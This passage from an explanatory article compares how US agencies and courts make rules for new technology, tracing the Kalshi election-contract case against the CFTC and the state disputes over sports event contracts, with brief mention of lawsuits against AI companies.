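# Courts and Agencies as Makers of Rules for New Technology: Prediction Markets, AI Lawsuits and Frontier AI

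## How do agencies and courts each make rules for a new product?

In the United States, the legal rules for a new product come from legislatures, agencies and courts. Legislatures pass statutes, mostly in broad terms and seldom with future inventions in mind. Specialised government agencies fill in the statutes with detailed regulations. One is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees trading in futures and similar financial contracts. Courts settle disputes one at a time, and later judges follow the reasons that earlier judges gave. If no statute or regulation fits a new activity, the rules for it may in practice come mainly from lawsuits and settlements, which is called governance by litigation.

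Two recent industries have developed largely this way. Kalshi runs an exchange where customers trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. It was able to offer contracts on the 2024 US elections because it had beaten the CFTC in court. AI companies are defending lawsuits from authors, newspapers, bereaved families and state governments under laws much older than chatbots.

Suppose a company makes a headband that passes a weak electric current through the scalp to help the wearer fall asleep. No existing law mentions it. It burns the skin of a few users in every thousand, and nobody outside the company knows that yet.

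### The agency route

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Suppose that Congress, decades ago, told a federal agency to protect the public from dangerous household devices. The agency's lawyers must first satisfy themselves that a headband is such a device. (Whether judges should defer to their reading of an unclear statute is a large question of its own.)

Many things can then prompt the agency to start making a rule. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) lists new technologies, accidents, presidential directives, petitions and lawsuits among the common triggers. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies must act, also gives any interested person the right to petition for a new rule or the repeal of an old one, though the agency can refuse (FindLaw, *5 U.S.C. § 553*).

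Suppose the staff decide that no headband may deliver more than two milliamps. The agency publishes this limit as a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites the legal authority it relies on. If the rule is "significant", a White House office reviews its costs and benefits and its fit with the President's policies before publication, according to *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. President Trump has added a "ten-for-one rule", which requires an agency to find ten old regulations to repeal for each new one it wants.

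The public then comments, usually for 30 to 60 days and sometimes for 180 or more. The manufacturer sends test data, a rival firm asks for a stricter limit that it already meets, and a sleep clinic warns that two milliamps does nothing. Ten thousand form letters carry little weight, because the agency may not decide by the number of comments on each side. It must base its conclusions on the rulemaking record, meaning the comments, data and expert opinion it has gathered. If someone submits persuasive new evidence, the agency may revise the proposal, publish a second one or drop the rule.

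The agency publishes the final rule with its reasons and its answers to the main criticisms, and the rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. In an emergency, an agency that can show good cause can skip the proposal and issue a rule that applies at once. A valid rule of this kind binds everyone, including a headband company founded next year. A federal appeals court wrote in 1987 that when an agency issues such a rule, "the agency stands in the place of Congress and makes law".

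If a company then sells a three-milliamp model, the agency can bring an enforcement action before its own officials or in court, depending on its statute. Some statutes let an agency act before anyone breaks the rule. The Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2026) against Wisconsin quotes, allows the CFTC to sue a person who "is about to engage" in a violation.

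The manufacturer can challenge the rule in court through judicial review. Under the APA, a judge may throw out a rule that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's statutory authority, violates a constitutional right or was made without a required procedural step, but she does not set a new milliamp limit herself. A court can also compel an agency to take action that it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed.

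Estimates of how long rulemaking takes vary. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 16 rules. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. *What Regulatory Ossification*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, gives a median of 401 days, with 46.3 per cent of rulemakings finished within a year. These figures conflict less than they seem to. The rule that took nearly 14 years raises GAO's average, and GAO had limited information to work from. Cato counts only from the first notice, by which time the agency may have done much of its work. Times also vary by office. Cato puts the air-pollution staff of the Environmental Protection Agency at 2.5 years for a significant rule, and the agency that runs Medicare at just over one. For the headband, one to four years is a reasonable guess.

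### Agencies that decide case by case

Instead of making a general rule, the agency could have opened a proceeding against one manufacturer, found its headband unsafe and ordered it off the market. Lawyers call this kind of decision an order. It formally applies only to the firm it names, but competitors will read it and adjust. Licences are also orders. Kalshi, for example, runs its exchange under an individual CFTC order of November 2020.

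The classic case on agencies making rules through individual decisions is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers profit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising, although no rule had forbidden the purchases. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order and left the choice between general rules and individual decisions mainly to the agency's informed discretion. The managers therefore learned the rule only after they had broken it, which is also the usual complaint about rules made by courts.

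Lawson and Postell (2024) argue that lawyers have read far too much into *Chenery*, and that agency lawmaking through individual cases raises constitutional doubts serious enough to justify a strong presumption against it. They are arguing for a change in the law, and they acknowledge that the permissive reading is the conventional one. So "an agency decided" can mean either a rule for a whole industry after months of public comment or a ruling on one firm with no public comment.

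### The court route

Suppose that no agency acts, and a man in Milwaukee wakes up with a burned forehead. He files a complaint, the document that opens a civil lawsuit. *Civil Cases*, a page on the federal judiciary's U.S. Courts website, lists what it must do: describe his injury, explain how the defendant caused it and ask for a remedy. His claim rests on product liability, the old state law that makes sellers pay for injuries from defective goods. A state court can hear the case, and so can a federal court if the manufacturer is based in another state and more than $75,000 is at stake.

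A plaintiff can ask for money or for an injunction, a court order that requires or forbids some act. The U.S. Courts' guide to civil cases for journalists describes three stages of injunction. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notifying the other side, but it lasts at most 14 days. A preliminary injunction can last until after a trial, and a plaintiff who wins may get a permanent one. A plaintiff can also ask only for a declaratory judgment, which states the parties' rights without ordering anything.

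The manufacturer has 21 days to answer, and it will probably file a motion to dismiss first, arguing that the law offers no remedy even if everything in the complaint is true. It might contend that the fault lay in the headband's app, and that an app is not a "product". For new technology, this stage often matters more than the trial, because the judge has to decide whether an old law covers the technology at all. The manufacturer can also challenge the plaintiff's standing, meaning his connection to a harm of his own. A worried neighbour who has never worn the headband would lose on that ground.

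If the case survives, discovery begins. Each side must hand over relevant documents, and witnesses answer the lawyers' questions under oath. The man's lawyers find the company's internal burn statistics at this stage. The public may never see them, because evidence exchanged in discovery does not automatically enter the trial record. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when no important fact is in dispute. If the case goes to trial, the man needs to show only that his account is more likely true than not.

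The vast majority of cases end before trial, many of them in a settlement whose terms the parties can often keep secret. Those who settle give up their right to appeal. A settlement also creates no precedent, so if the company settles with the man, the next burned customer has no ruling from his case to rely on.

A class action can make small claims, such as 50,000 burns of $200 each, worth a lawyer's time by combining them. One or a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim, provided a judge agrees that the claims are similar enough to decide together. In the usual suit for money, the outcome binds every member who does not opt out. A judge must also approve any settlement as fair, so the terms ordinarily become public. A large settlement can change how a whole industry behaves without any court having ruled on the law.

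### Appeals, precedent and the map

A losing party can usually appeal. The federal system has 94 district courts, which hold the trials. Above them are 12 regional courts of appeals, each covering a territory called a circuit, and a thirteenth appeals court for patents and other special subjects. Appeals go to three judges, who take no new evidence and generally accept the trial court's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. According to another guide from U.S. Courts, judges decide more than 80 per cent of federal appeals on written briefs alone.

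A district judge's opinion generally does not bind other district judges (Schafer 2018). An appeals court's ruling binds all the lower courts in its circuit. Once a three-judge panel has published an opinion, later panels must follow it, though the full circuit court can reconsider it, according to the Justice Department's introduction to the courts. Judges outside the circuit may consider the opinion but don't have to follow it. On the meaning of state law, such as product liability law, the state's own supreme court has the last word.

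When two federal appeals courts disagree on a question of federal law, they create a circuit split that only the Supreme Court or Congress can resolve. The appeals courts handle more than 50,000 cases a year, according to U.S. Courts, but the Supreme Court hears argument in fewer than 100. It has issued only about 55 full rulings in each recent term, according to Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*. He counted three appeals courts divided two to one in November 2026 over whether state gambling law applies to Kalshi's sports contracts, with three petitions waiting at the Supreme Court. Tupikova (2026), in *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court to Hear New Jersey's Kalshi*, reported that two associations of gaming regulators had already complained to the justices that the same contract is immune from state law in New Jersey but subject to it elsewhere.

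### How the routes differ in practice

An agency can start an inquiry into headbands on its own, but a judge has to wait for someone to sue. The plaintiff picks the defendant, the legal claim and, within limits, the court. Courts therefore take up questions about a new product in an order that depends on who has a grievance and a lawyer, and they may reach the most dangerous feature last.

An agency can also make a rule before a product burns anyone, while a suit for damages requires that someone has already been burned. The difference is smaller in practice, because agencies often act only after an accident, a plaintiff facing imminent harm can seek an injunction, and a company that fears lawsuits may lower the product's current on its own.

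Neither agencies nor courts clearly get better information. An agency accepts comments from anyone and employs engineers to read them. A judge sees mostly what two opposing parties choose to present, and customers who like the headband as it is are not part of the case. But discovery can require disclosure of the burn statistics, while people who comment on a proposed rule do not have to disclose damaging documents. An agency can demand such records only if its statute gives it the power.

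Mistakes are hard to correct in both systems. An agency that wants to raise its limit from two milliamps to three must repeat notice and comment. Congress can then cancel the new rule by a fast-track resolution or deny the agency money to carry it out. In court, better data on scalp burns will not reopen a precedent by itself. A mistaken precedent lasts until a new case brings the same question to judges who can overrule it, or until a legislature rewrites the statute.

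### Three lawsuits that look alike

News reports often lump together suits that ask judges to decide quite different things.

Sometimes a company sues its regulator, as Kalshi did in 2023 after the CFTC barred its election contracts. The judge decides whether the agency had the power it used. If the headband company wins such a suit, the two-milliamp limit no longer applies, and no other limit replaces it.

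In other cases, someone sues a company under existing law for injuring them or copying their work. *The New York Times* did so in 2023 over OpenAI's use of its articles to train AI models. A plaintiff who wins gets money and perhaps an injunction, and other companies must take the court's interpretation of the old law into account. Governments can sue too. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recounts that on 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, alleging among other things that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. They filed separately, each in their own state's courts, so the courts may reach different answers.

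Governments also sue each other over who may regulate. The legal issue is usually preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Because the Constitution makes federal law supreme, a state law gives way if Congress has expressly overridden it, if it conflicts with federal law, or if federal regulation leaves the states no room. On 23 April 2026 Wisconsin sued Kalshi and four other companies, calling their sports contracts illegal gambling. Five days later the United States and the CFTC sued Wisconsin, claiming that federal law gives the agency "exclusive jurisdiction" over those contracts and asking for an injunction. The CFTC had begun this campaign on 2 April by suing Illinois, Arizona and Connecticut, a step it described as unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Sues States Over Prediction Markets in ‘Unprecedented’ Move* (2026). The federal government sued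 Arkansas on 12 November, as Romero (2026) reported in *Feds and CFTC sue Arkansas over prediction market crackdown*. Federal wins in these cases would establish who sets the rules without deciding what the rules should be.

One case can combine these disputes. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. In August 2026, while a federal judge was considering an injunction, the Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The filing put the federal government and a state on opposite sides of a private company's lawsuit.

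## How did a lawsuit put election contracts on the market?

Kalshi's lawsuit against the CFTC was simpler than the Minnesota case. The company challenged a single agency order, and the result depended on the meaning of two words, "gaming" and "involve", in a provision that Congress passed in 2010.

### What a 55-cent contract buys

Regulators call the products on Kalshi's exchange event contracts. The disputed ones paid out depending on whether a named party would control the House of Representatives or the Senate. Suppose a "yes" contract on Democratic control of the House costs 55 cents. If the Democrats win the House, the holder collects one dollar and gains 45 cents. If they don't, the holder loses the 55 cents. Someone else must pay 45 cents for the matching "no" contract, and the winner collects the combined dollar. Trading sets the price, not Kalshi. If the price rises to 70 cents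 the week before the election, the holder can sell then and keep the difference.

The price is also a rough forecast. A trader who puts the Democrats' chances at 60 per cent expects a 55-cent contract to return 60 cents on average, so she buys, and buyers like her push the price up. In the complaint that opened the lawsuit, Kalshi (2023) argued that such prices give the public information about political risk that polls often cannot. It also argued that the contracts let businesses hedge by taking a position that pays off when something else goes wrong for them.

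A solar installer that will lose a $100,000 subsidy if one party wins the House could buy 100,000 "yes" contracts on that party for $55,000. If the party wins, the installer loses the subsidy but collects $100,000 from the contracts. If the party loses, the contracts are worthless but the installer keeps the subsidy. Either way it is out $55,000, so it has swapped a gamble on $100,000 for a certain cost of $55,000, much as it would by buying insurance. Kalshi quoted Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and called this kind of risk "conceptually identical to climate risk, business interruption risk" and others that firms manage through financial markets. Kalshi added that big financial institutions already designed custom products to protect large corporate clients against Brexit and the 2016 election.

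The commissioners answered in the CFTC's *In the Matter of the Certification by KalshiEX LLC of Derivatives Contracts*, the 2023 order that banned the product. Their objection applies well to the installer, whose subsidy would not end just because the House changed hands. The Senate would have to agree, the President would have to sign, and a few members of the majority might defect. The contract also pays the same dollar whether the installer loses everything or nothing. An election contract is therefore an imprecise hedge, though many firms would prefer that to none. The commissioners had a stronger case when they doubted that people with such exposures would do most of the trading. But no licensed American exchange had yet offered contracts on elections, so neither side had the trading data to settle this.

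### How Congress loosened the rules and partly tightened them

From 1974 to 2000, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval to list a new contract and had to show that the contract was not contrary to the public interest. The agency took this to include an "economic purpose" test, which required that businesses could be expected to use the contract for hedging or for setting prices more than occasionally. According to the CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the agency never refused a futures contract for lack of an economic purpose, and it approved contracts on barge freight rates and the temperature in Atlanta.

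Congress repealed the requirement in 2000. Since then an exchange has been able to certify for itself that a contract complies with the law and start trading it the next business day.

Congress limited that freedom in 2010 by adding the special rule through the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the 2008 financial crisis. The rule lets the CFTC bar an event contract that it finds contrary to the public interest, but only if the contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity that breaks a federal or state law, or a "similar activity" that the CFTC has identified in a general regulation.

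Congress explained almost nothing about what it meant by this. The only discussion on record is a short exchange on the Senate floor. Dianne Feinstein asked whether the CFTC could treat a contract as gaming if people used it mainly to speculate. "That is our intent," replied Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision. She added that contracts on the Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby or the Masters golf tournament would be "used solely for gambling".

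Congress dealt with another product more directly in the same Act. In June 2010 the CFTC had approved contracts on new films' box-office receipts, over objections from the studios. A month later Congress excluded box-office receipts, but not elections, from the legal definition of a commodity, and the film contracts never traded.

In 2011 the CFTC turned the special rule into Regulation 40.11. Congress had written that the agency "may determine" that a contract involving a listed activity is against the public interest, but under the regulation exchanges "shall not list" any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" a listed activity. On its face, this is a flat ban with a wider reach. The regulation also created the 90-day review, during which the CFTC asks the exchange to hold off on trading. The agency agreed with a commenter that "gaming" needed a definition and said it might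 supply one later.

It had not done so when an exchange called Nadex certified 14 political contracts, four on control of Congress and ten on the candidates for President. The CFTC barred them all on 2 April 2012. It reasoned that gaming means gambling, that gambling includes betting on elections, and that trading the contracts amounted to such betting. It also revived the economic purpose test, which it read into the discussion between the two senators, and worried that the contracts could damage the integrity of elections. For more than a decade this order was the agency's only public interpretation of the special rule. In 2026 the CFTC wrote that it now believes the order's reasoning was wrong.

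### The ban of September 2023

In 2022 Kalshi asked the CFTC to approve contracts on control of Congress, then withdrew them. On 12 June 2023 it took the quicker route of certifying a revised version itself. The terms barred candidates, members of Congress, paid campaign staff and employees of major polling firms from trading. They also allowed much larger stakes than Americans could legally place elsewhere. PredictIt, a political market run from a New Zealand university with the permission of CFTC staff, capped each person at $850, and the University of Iowa's research market had a $500 cap. Kalshi's contracts came in lots of 5,000, so the smallest order at 55 cents each would have cost $2,750. Some traders could have staked as much as $100 million.

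The CFTC opened a 90-day review on 23 June, over the dissent of two of its five commissioners, and invited public comment. More than 600 of the 1,378 comments it received raised concerns about election integrity. One was a letter from six senators who warned against a large, for-profit market in political betting.

On 22 September 2023 the agency banned the contracts, largely for the reasons it had given Nadex. It added a second ground, that the contracts involved unlawful activity because many states outlaw betting on elections. Caroline Pham abstained. In her *Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham Regarding Political Event Contracts* (2023), issued that day, she explained that a federal appeals court's order in a case about PredictIt might prevent the agency from acting at all.

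Summer Mersinger was the only dissenter. Her main complaint, in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Order on Certified Derivatives* (Mersinger, 2023), was that Congress had told the agency to deal with activities not on the list by making a general rule, with notice and public comment, and in 13 years it had not done so. She stressed that she was not endorsing the contracts. She also argued that they did not depend on elections at all, because they would pay out according to the party of the Speaker of the House or the Senate's president pro tempore, whom the members choose and who need not come from the majority party. She was right about the constitutional law, but anyone buying a contract on the House would think of it as a bet on the election, and the judge who heard Kalshi's case treated it as one.

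### Why the judge ruled for Kalshi

Kalshi sued in November 2023. In *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2024), Judge Jia Cobb of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled without a trial, based on the documents the agency had compiled. She had to decide only whether the special rule covered these contracts. If it did not, the CFTC had no authority to consider whether they were good for the public.

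Cobb began with the word "gaming". Congress had not defined it, so she used its ordinary dictionary meaning of playing games, or playing games for stakes. The CFTC had equated gaming with gambling, taken from a law on internet gambling the idea of staking something of value on "a contest of others", and reasoned that an election is a contest. Cobb objected that the internet gambling law never uses the word "gaming". The one federal statute she knew of that does use it, on gambling run by Native American tribes, deals with games such as bingo and blackjack. Poker is both gaming and gambling, she wrote, but it does not follow that all gambling is gaming. The CFTC had also never challenged Kalshi's contracts on who would win an Oscar, although the Academy Awards are a contest too.

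To support its definition, the agency had cited state laws that define gambling as staking something on a game, a contest or any uncertain event. Everyone who buys an event contract stakes something on an uncertain event. If gaming meant gambling in this sense, the CFTC could review every event contract on every exchange, and Congress would have had no reason to write a list. The agency objected that it had relied only on the part about contests. Cobb replied that it could not treat the two words as synonyms and then count only some gambling as gaming. Her reply was a little unfair to the commissioners, who had explained in their order that ordinary futures do not depend on a contest between people.

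The agency's second ground was that the contracts involved unlawful activity because many states forbid betting on elections. But many states also define illegal gambling as a bet on any uncertain event, so by the same logic a contract on snowfall would involve unlawful activity. The CFTC answered that those broader laws do not count because federal law overrides state laws that would ban all event contracts. Cobb could not see why federal law would override a state ban on every event contract but not a ban on one type.

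The rest of the argument was about what has to "involve" the listed activity. The CFTC said it was enough if trading the contract involved the activity, while Kalshi said the event on which the contract pays had to involve it. The agency's best textual point was that Congress had used two expressions in the same sentence, "based upon" for the event and "involve" for the activity, and that different words should mean different things. On that reading, a contract could involve gaming without being based on it.

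Cobb agreed that "involve" was the broader word, but she found that the agency's reading did not fit the rest of the list. Nobody commits an assassination by buying a contract, and trading cannot amount to war or terrorism. For those entries, the only workable reading is that the underlying event must relate to the activity. Because one verb governs the whole list, it must mean the same thing for gaming and unlawful activity. Her reading was still broad, since a contract on weapons sales or troop deployments could involve war. But the question of which party will run the House relates to politics and Congress, and nobody had identified anything illegal in it, or any game. Cobb wrote that the contracts "involve elections, which are neither" gaming nor unlawful activity.

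The CFTC also argued that if only the underlying event counts, the gaming category would be empty, because a football match is a game and not "gaming". The judge's definition answered this by including playing games, so the category covers the Super Bowl. Even a narrower definition would cover a contract on the World Series of Poker. The CFTC may therefore review contracts on sports, which soon became the bigger dispute.

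The Senate exchange supported the agency more than Cobb acknowledged. Feinstein had asked about how people use a contract, whatever its subject, and Lincoln had agreed with her. Cobb cited precedent for treating such remarks with extreme caution and pointed out that Lincoln's examples were all sporting events. Cobb's caution seems right, because Feinstein's test would treat a great many ordinary speculative derivatives as gaming, and Congress did not enact that test.

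### What the CFTC had on its side

Cobb did not address the agency's practical argument. The commissioners had listed statutes from 21 states that ban or restrict betting on elections, together with court decisions going back to the 1820s. A Georgia court wrote in 1857 that such bets "strike at the foundations of popular institutions". Congress had mentioned state law in the special rule, presumably so that the CFTC would consider it. On Cobb's reading, state law can trigger a review only if the underlying event is illegal, such as a robbery, and never because a state considers a certain kind of bet harmful. This is a drawback of her interpretation, even if the alternative was unworkable.

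The agency also feared that the contracts could harm elections themselves. People might vote for the candidate they had money on. Someone might publish a fake poll to move the price, or move the price to make a candidate look like a winner. Kalshi's ban on trading by insiders would not stop a campaign employee from putting out a misleading poll, and it did not cover volunteers, consultants or donors. Corn futures prices follow government crop forecasts, but election contract prices would depend largely on polls that nobody regulates. If something looked wrong, the agency could have to investigate an election, even though it was a commodities regulator.

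Kalshi replied that honest traders correct false information because they profit from doing so. Cobb acknowledged the concern but did not weigh these arguments, because she had found that the special rule did not apply and the public interest was therefore no longer a question for her.

### Eight hours of trading, then five weeks

Cobb cancelled the ban on 6 September 2024 and published her reasons on the 12th. That day the CFTC asked her to suspend the ruling while it appealed, and she refused. Kalshi listed its contracts at once. They had traded for about eight hours when the D.C. Circuit appeals court ordered a temporary halt while it considered the agency's request (*KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, 2024).

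On 2 October, three appeals judges denied the CFTC's request to suspend the ruling during its appeal. To get a suspension, a party must show, among other things, that it or the public would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Millett (2024), writing for the court in *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, called the underlying legal question "close and difficult" but did not decide it, because the CFTC had not shown such harm.

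The agency's evidence was thin. Its one fake poll, from July 2017, showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. Her price on PredictIt fell that day from 78 cents to 63 and ended at 70. Millett noted that the poll had almost no detectable long-term effect, and that companies had also put out apparently fraudulent polls in 2009 and 2010 with no sign that they meant to move betting markets. The agency also cited a trader who placed large bets on Mitt Romney in 2012, perhaps to make his campaign look healthier, but other traders had easily spotted him. The CFTC could offer no other examples from the 36 years in which Americans had bet on elections in small or unlicensed markets. Those markets were mostly tiny, though, so the shortage of examples is weak evidence about a market that would accept up to $100 million from a single trader. The court recognised some of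 this uncertainty and invited the agency to come back with proof, for instance of campaigns urging their supporters to buy.

The contracts went live again five weeks before the election. *Elections Betting Pays Off for Now* (2024), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, noted that under the court's timetable the two sides would not finish filing their written arguments until 6 December, after the vote. The judges let Americans trade on the 2024 election on a licensed exchange because the CFTC had not proved immediate harm, and they thought either side could still win on the law.

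The appeals court heard arguments in January 2025, shortly before President Trump took office. On 5 May, before the court had ruled, the CFTC asked to drop the case. Matthews and Prentice reported for Reuters, citing a person with knowledge of the matter, that the commissioners had voted 3–0, with one abstaining. CoinDesk (2025) reported that each side would pay its own costs and that Kalshi gave up any right to sue the agency over the litigation. The court granted the request on 7 May.

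The agency's spokesperson confirmed the vote to Reuters but gave no reason for it. The most likely reason is a change of leadership. Pham had become acting chair, and in June 2023 she had voted against opening the review of Kalshi's contracts. In the reported terms, the agency did not concede that Cobb had read the statute correctly. Her ruling stands, but other courts are free to reject it because it is the opinion of one trial judge. State law is a separate threat. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent Nevada's challenge to Kalshi's election contracts back to a trial judge in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026).

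### Who wrote the rules?

Cobb interpreted a sentence that Congress had written 14 years earlier and struck down one agency order that conflicted with it. She set no conditions on election contracts, such as a cap on stakes, and did not ask how Kalshi would detect a fake poll. She had no power to do either.

The rules that applied in October 2024 therefore came from federal law and from Kalshi itself. Congress requires every exchange to monitor its trading and to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. Manipulating prices is a crime, and the CFTC can investigate it. In practice, the lawsuit left the more detailed rules to Kalshi, including the list of banned traders, the maximum stakes and the method of settlement. On PredictIt, by contrast, a letter by CFTC staff set the limits on stakes and numbers of traders.

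The CFTC had been deciding case by case, first with Nadex and then with Kalshi, and had never finished the general rule it mentioned in 2011, so the court was not overturning a careful regulation. Millett made the same point as Mersinger, that the agency "has long had—and still has—the power to forbid" these contracts by regulation, on the ground that they involve an activity similar to those on the list. This may be optimistic, because once a judge has held that elections are neither gaming nor unlawful activity, an exchange would surely argue that they are not similar to either.

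In a looser sense the lawsuit did make a rule. Any exchange can sue the CFTC in Washington, where the agency has its headquarters, so the whole industry could see from Cobb's reading how a similar case might go there. In June 2026 the agency proposed to adopt an event-focused meaning of "involve". It is hard to tell whether her opinion or the change of commissioners did more to cause this.

### Would deference have saved the ban?

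When Kalshi sued, federal judges still accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even where they might have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as deference, in June 2024, before Kalshi's case was decided.

Even under the old approach of deferring to agencies, the CFTC would probably have lost before Cobb. Judges deferred only when a statute was unclear, and she described her reading of "involve" as the only one that worked consistently. The three appeals judges, however, called the text "debatable". Agencies used to win cases over debatable text, especially when they had held a consistent view, as the CFTC had since 2012. Deference might well have saved the ban if the CFTC had continued its appeal. Kalshi could still have argued that the agency's findings on hedging and election integrity were arbitrary, a claim no court has examined.

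Judges may still give some weight to an agency's experience, even though they no longer have to accept its conclusions. Cobb noted in a footnote that the CFTC had not asked her to, so she did not consider it. Giving weight to the agency's experience might not have made much difference. Its long experience of derivatives markets helps it judge whether traders could manipulate a price or whether a solar installer could hedge with these contracts, but gives it no special insight into whether an election is a game.

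## Did the ruling settle who governs prediction markets?

Judge Cobb's ruling settled only a dispute between Kalshi and a federal agency over election contracts. The states had no part in the case, and she had no reason to consider whether they could treat Kalshi's contracts as unlicensed gambling. Within months Kalshi was selling contracts on football games, and states ordered it to stop.

### From elections to football

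Kalshi listed its first sports contracts in January 2025, certifying them itself as it had done with its election contracts. A "yes" contract on the Eagles to beat the Cowboys works like one on control of the House. The sports contract is hard to tell from a bet, except that another trader takes the other side instead of a bookmaker, and the customer can sell at half-time.

Cobb's ruling did little to protect sports contracts, because her definition of gaming left the CFTC free to review and bar them. Kalshi had itself argued in her court that the gaming category was for contracts on events like the Super Bowl, and Regulation 40.11 seemed to ban such contracts outright. But the CFTC, under its new leadership, barred none. The sports market therefore exists more because of the agency's inaction than because of Cobb's ruling, although exchanges had learned from the ruling that the agency could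 lose in court.

The market grew very fast. Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection with the Special Rule* puts trading in event contracts on all CFTC-regulated exchanges at more than $25 billion in 2025. Sports contracts drew about $6 billion from 1.55 million customer accounts in December 2025 alone, according to CFTC figures reported in Gayed (2026), *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. Another $545 million went into combination contracts, which, like a sportsbook's parlay, pay only if every one of several events happens.

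Consumers traded a record $30.8 billion of event contracts in November 2026, 475 per cent more than a year earlier, according to an estimate by Macquarie analyst Chad Beynon quoted in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026). Kalshi handled $20.1 billion of that total. Sports made up 58 per cent of Kalshi's volume, down from 91 per cent at the start of the year. Part of that drop presumably reflects November's midterm elections, so it may not last.

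Beynon also estimates that Americans traded $18.8 billion of sports contracts across the industry that month, slightly more than the $18.1 billion they staked with online sportsbooks. This comparison overstates the exchanges' relative size a little, because a trader who buys before kick-off and sells at half-time can add to an exchange's volume twice, while a sportsbook counts a stake once. Even so, in under two years the exchanges had built a sports market about as large as the legal online betting industry, which states had spent years licensing.

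States lose money and control when a customer moves from a sportsbook to an exchange. New York takes 51 per cent of online sportsbooks' revenue. Most states with legal sports betting set the minimum age at 21, while Kalshi accepts customers at 18. Texas licenses no sportsbooks, yet Texans can trade on Kalshi. Gayed, who writes for investors and welcomes the new federal rules, describes the contracts as "bypassing the patchwork" of state licences and taxes.

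Nevada's gambling regulator ordered Kalshi to stop in March 2025, and New Jersey's did the same later that month. Kalshi sued both in federal court, and both trial judges at first blocked the states from acting. The Nevada judge changed his mind and lifted his injunction in November 2025. Other states went to court themselves. *Prediction market roundup* (Rybaltowski, 2026) reported in July that New York is seeking $36 billion from Kalshi, nearly twice the value of everything customers traded on Kalshi in November 2026.

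### Is a football contract a swap?

Most of these cases depend on the meaning of "swap". In ordinary finance, a swap is an agreement between two parties to exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. In 2010 Congress defined the term much more broadly. The definition includes a contract whose payment depends on whether, or to what extent, an event occurs, if the event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Another provision gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on the exchanges it licenses.

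Kalshi's argument combines the two provisions. Suppose a bar in Philadelphia takes in an extra $20,000 for every home playoff game. If the Eagles lose this weekend, there will be no more home games, so the result has a financial consequence for the bar, as it does for hotels, broadcasters and sellers with championship shirts in stock. Kalshi concludes that a contract on the result is a swap. Because Kalshi is a licensed exchange, it argues that only the CFTC may regulate the trading, and that New Jersey cannot require a gambling licence for it, just as the state could not require one for trading wheat futures.

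The special rule supports this argument. It would have been odd for Congress to let the CFTC decide whether to bar gaming contracts if such contracts could never fall within its jurisdiction.

The states reply that Kalshi's reading of the law would make ordinary sports bets swaps too. A $20 casino bet on the Eagles, for example, also pays out based on an event with financial consequences. Federal law forbids ordinary people to trade swaps anywhere but on a licensed exchange, so every sportsbook in the country would have been breaking federal law for years without the CFTC objecting.

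The history also supports the states. When Congress wrote the definition in 2010, a 1992 federal statute still prevented most states from legalising sports betting, and the Supreme Court did not strike it down until 2018. Kalshi's argument requires Congress to have opened a route to nationwide sports betting through financial law while that statute was in force, apparently without anyone in Congress noticing. Lincoln's remark to the Senate about the Super Bowl also counts against Kalshi's argument, because she offered it as a reason to let the CFTC stop such contracts.

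Judges also generally presume that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers, which include regulating gambling, unless it makes that intention clear. Elsewhere in the Commodity Exchange Act, Congress expressly overrode state gaming laws for certain derivatives that the Act otherwise leaves mostly unregulated. The states infer that it would have done the same for licensed exchanges if it had wanted to. Kalshi can answer that a grant of exclusive jurisdiction already overrides those laws.

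Regulation 40.11 was a problem for Kalshi, because if a federal regulation banned gaming contracts, it is hard to see why federal law would protect them from the states. Kalshi denied that the regulation was a flat ban, but the regulation's wording did not help its case.

Read alone, the definition favours Kalshi. The sportsbook problem is the most serious objection to its case, because any limit that excludes a casino bet is likely to exclude Kalshi's contract too, unless the limit depends on where the customer trades. The definition contains no such limit, and in October 2026 the CFTC tried to add one by regulation.

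### The appeals courts disagree

The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled two to one for Kalshi on 6 April 2026, upholding the trial judge's injunction against the state. The majority accepted that the sports contracts were swaps. It took a narrow view of the field that federal law occupies, defining it as trading on licensed exchanges rather than gambling in general, and concluded that New Jersey could not apply its gambling law there. Judge Jane Roth dissented because she saw almost no difference between Kalshi's products and those of online sportsbooks.

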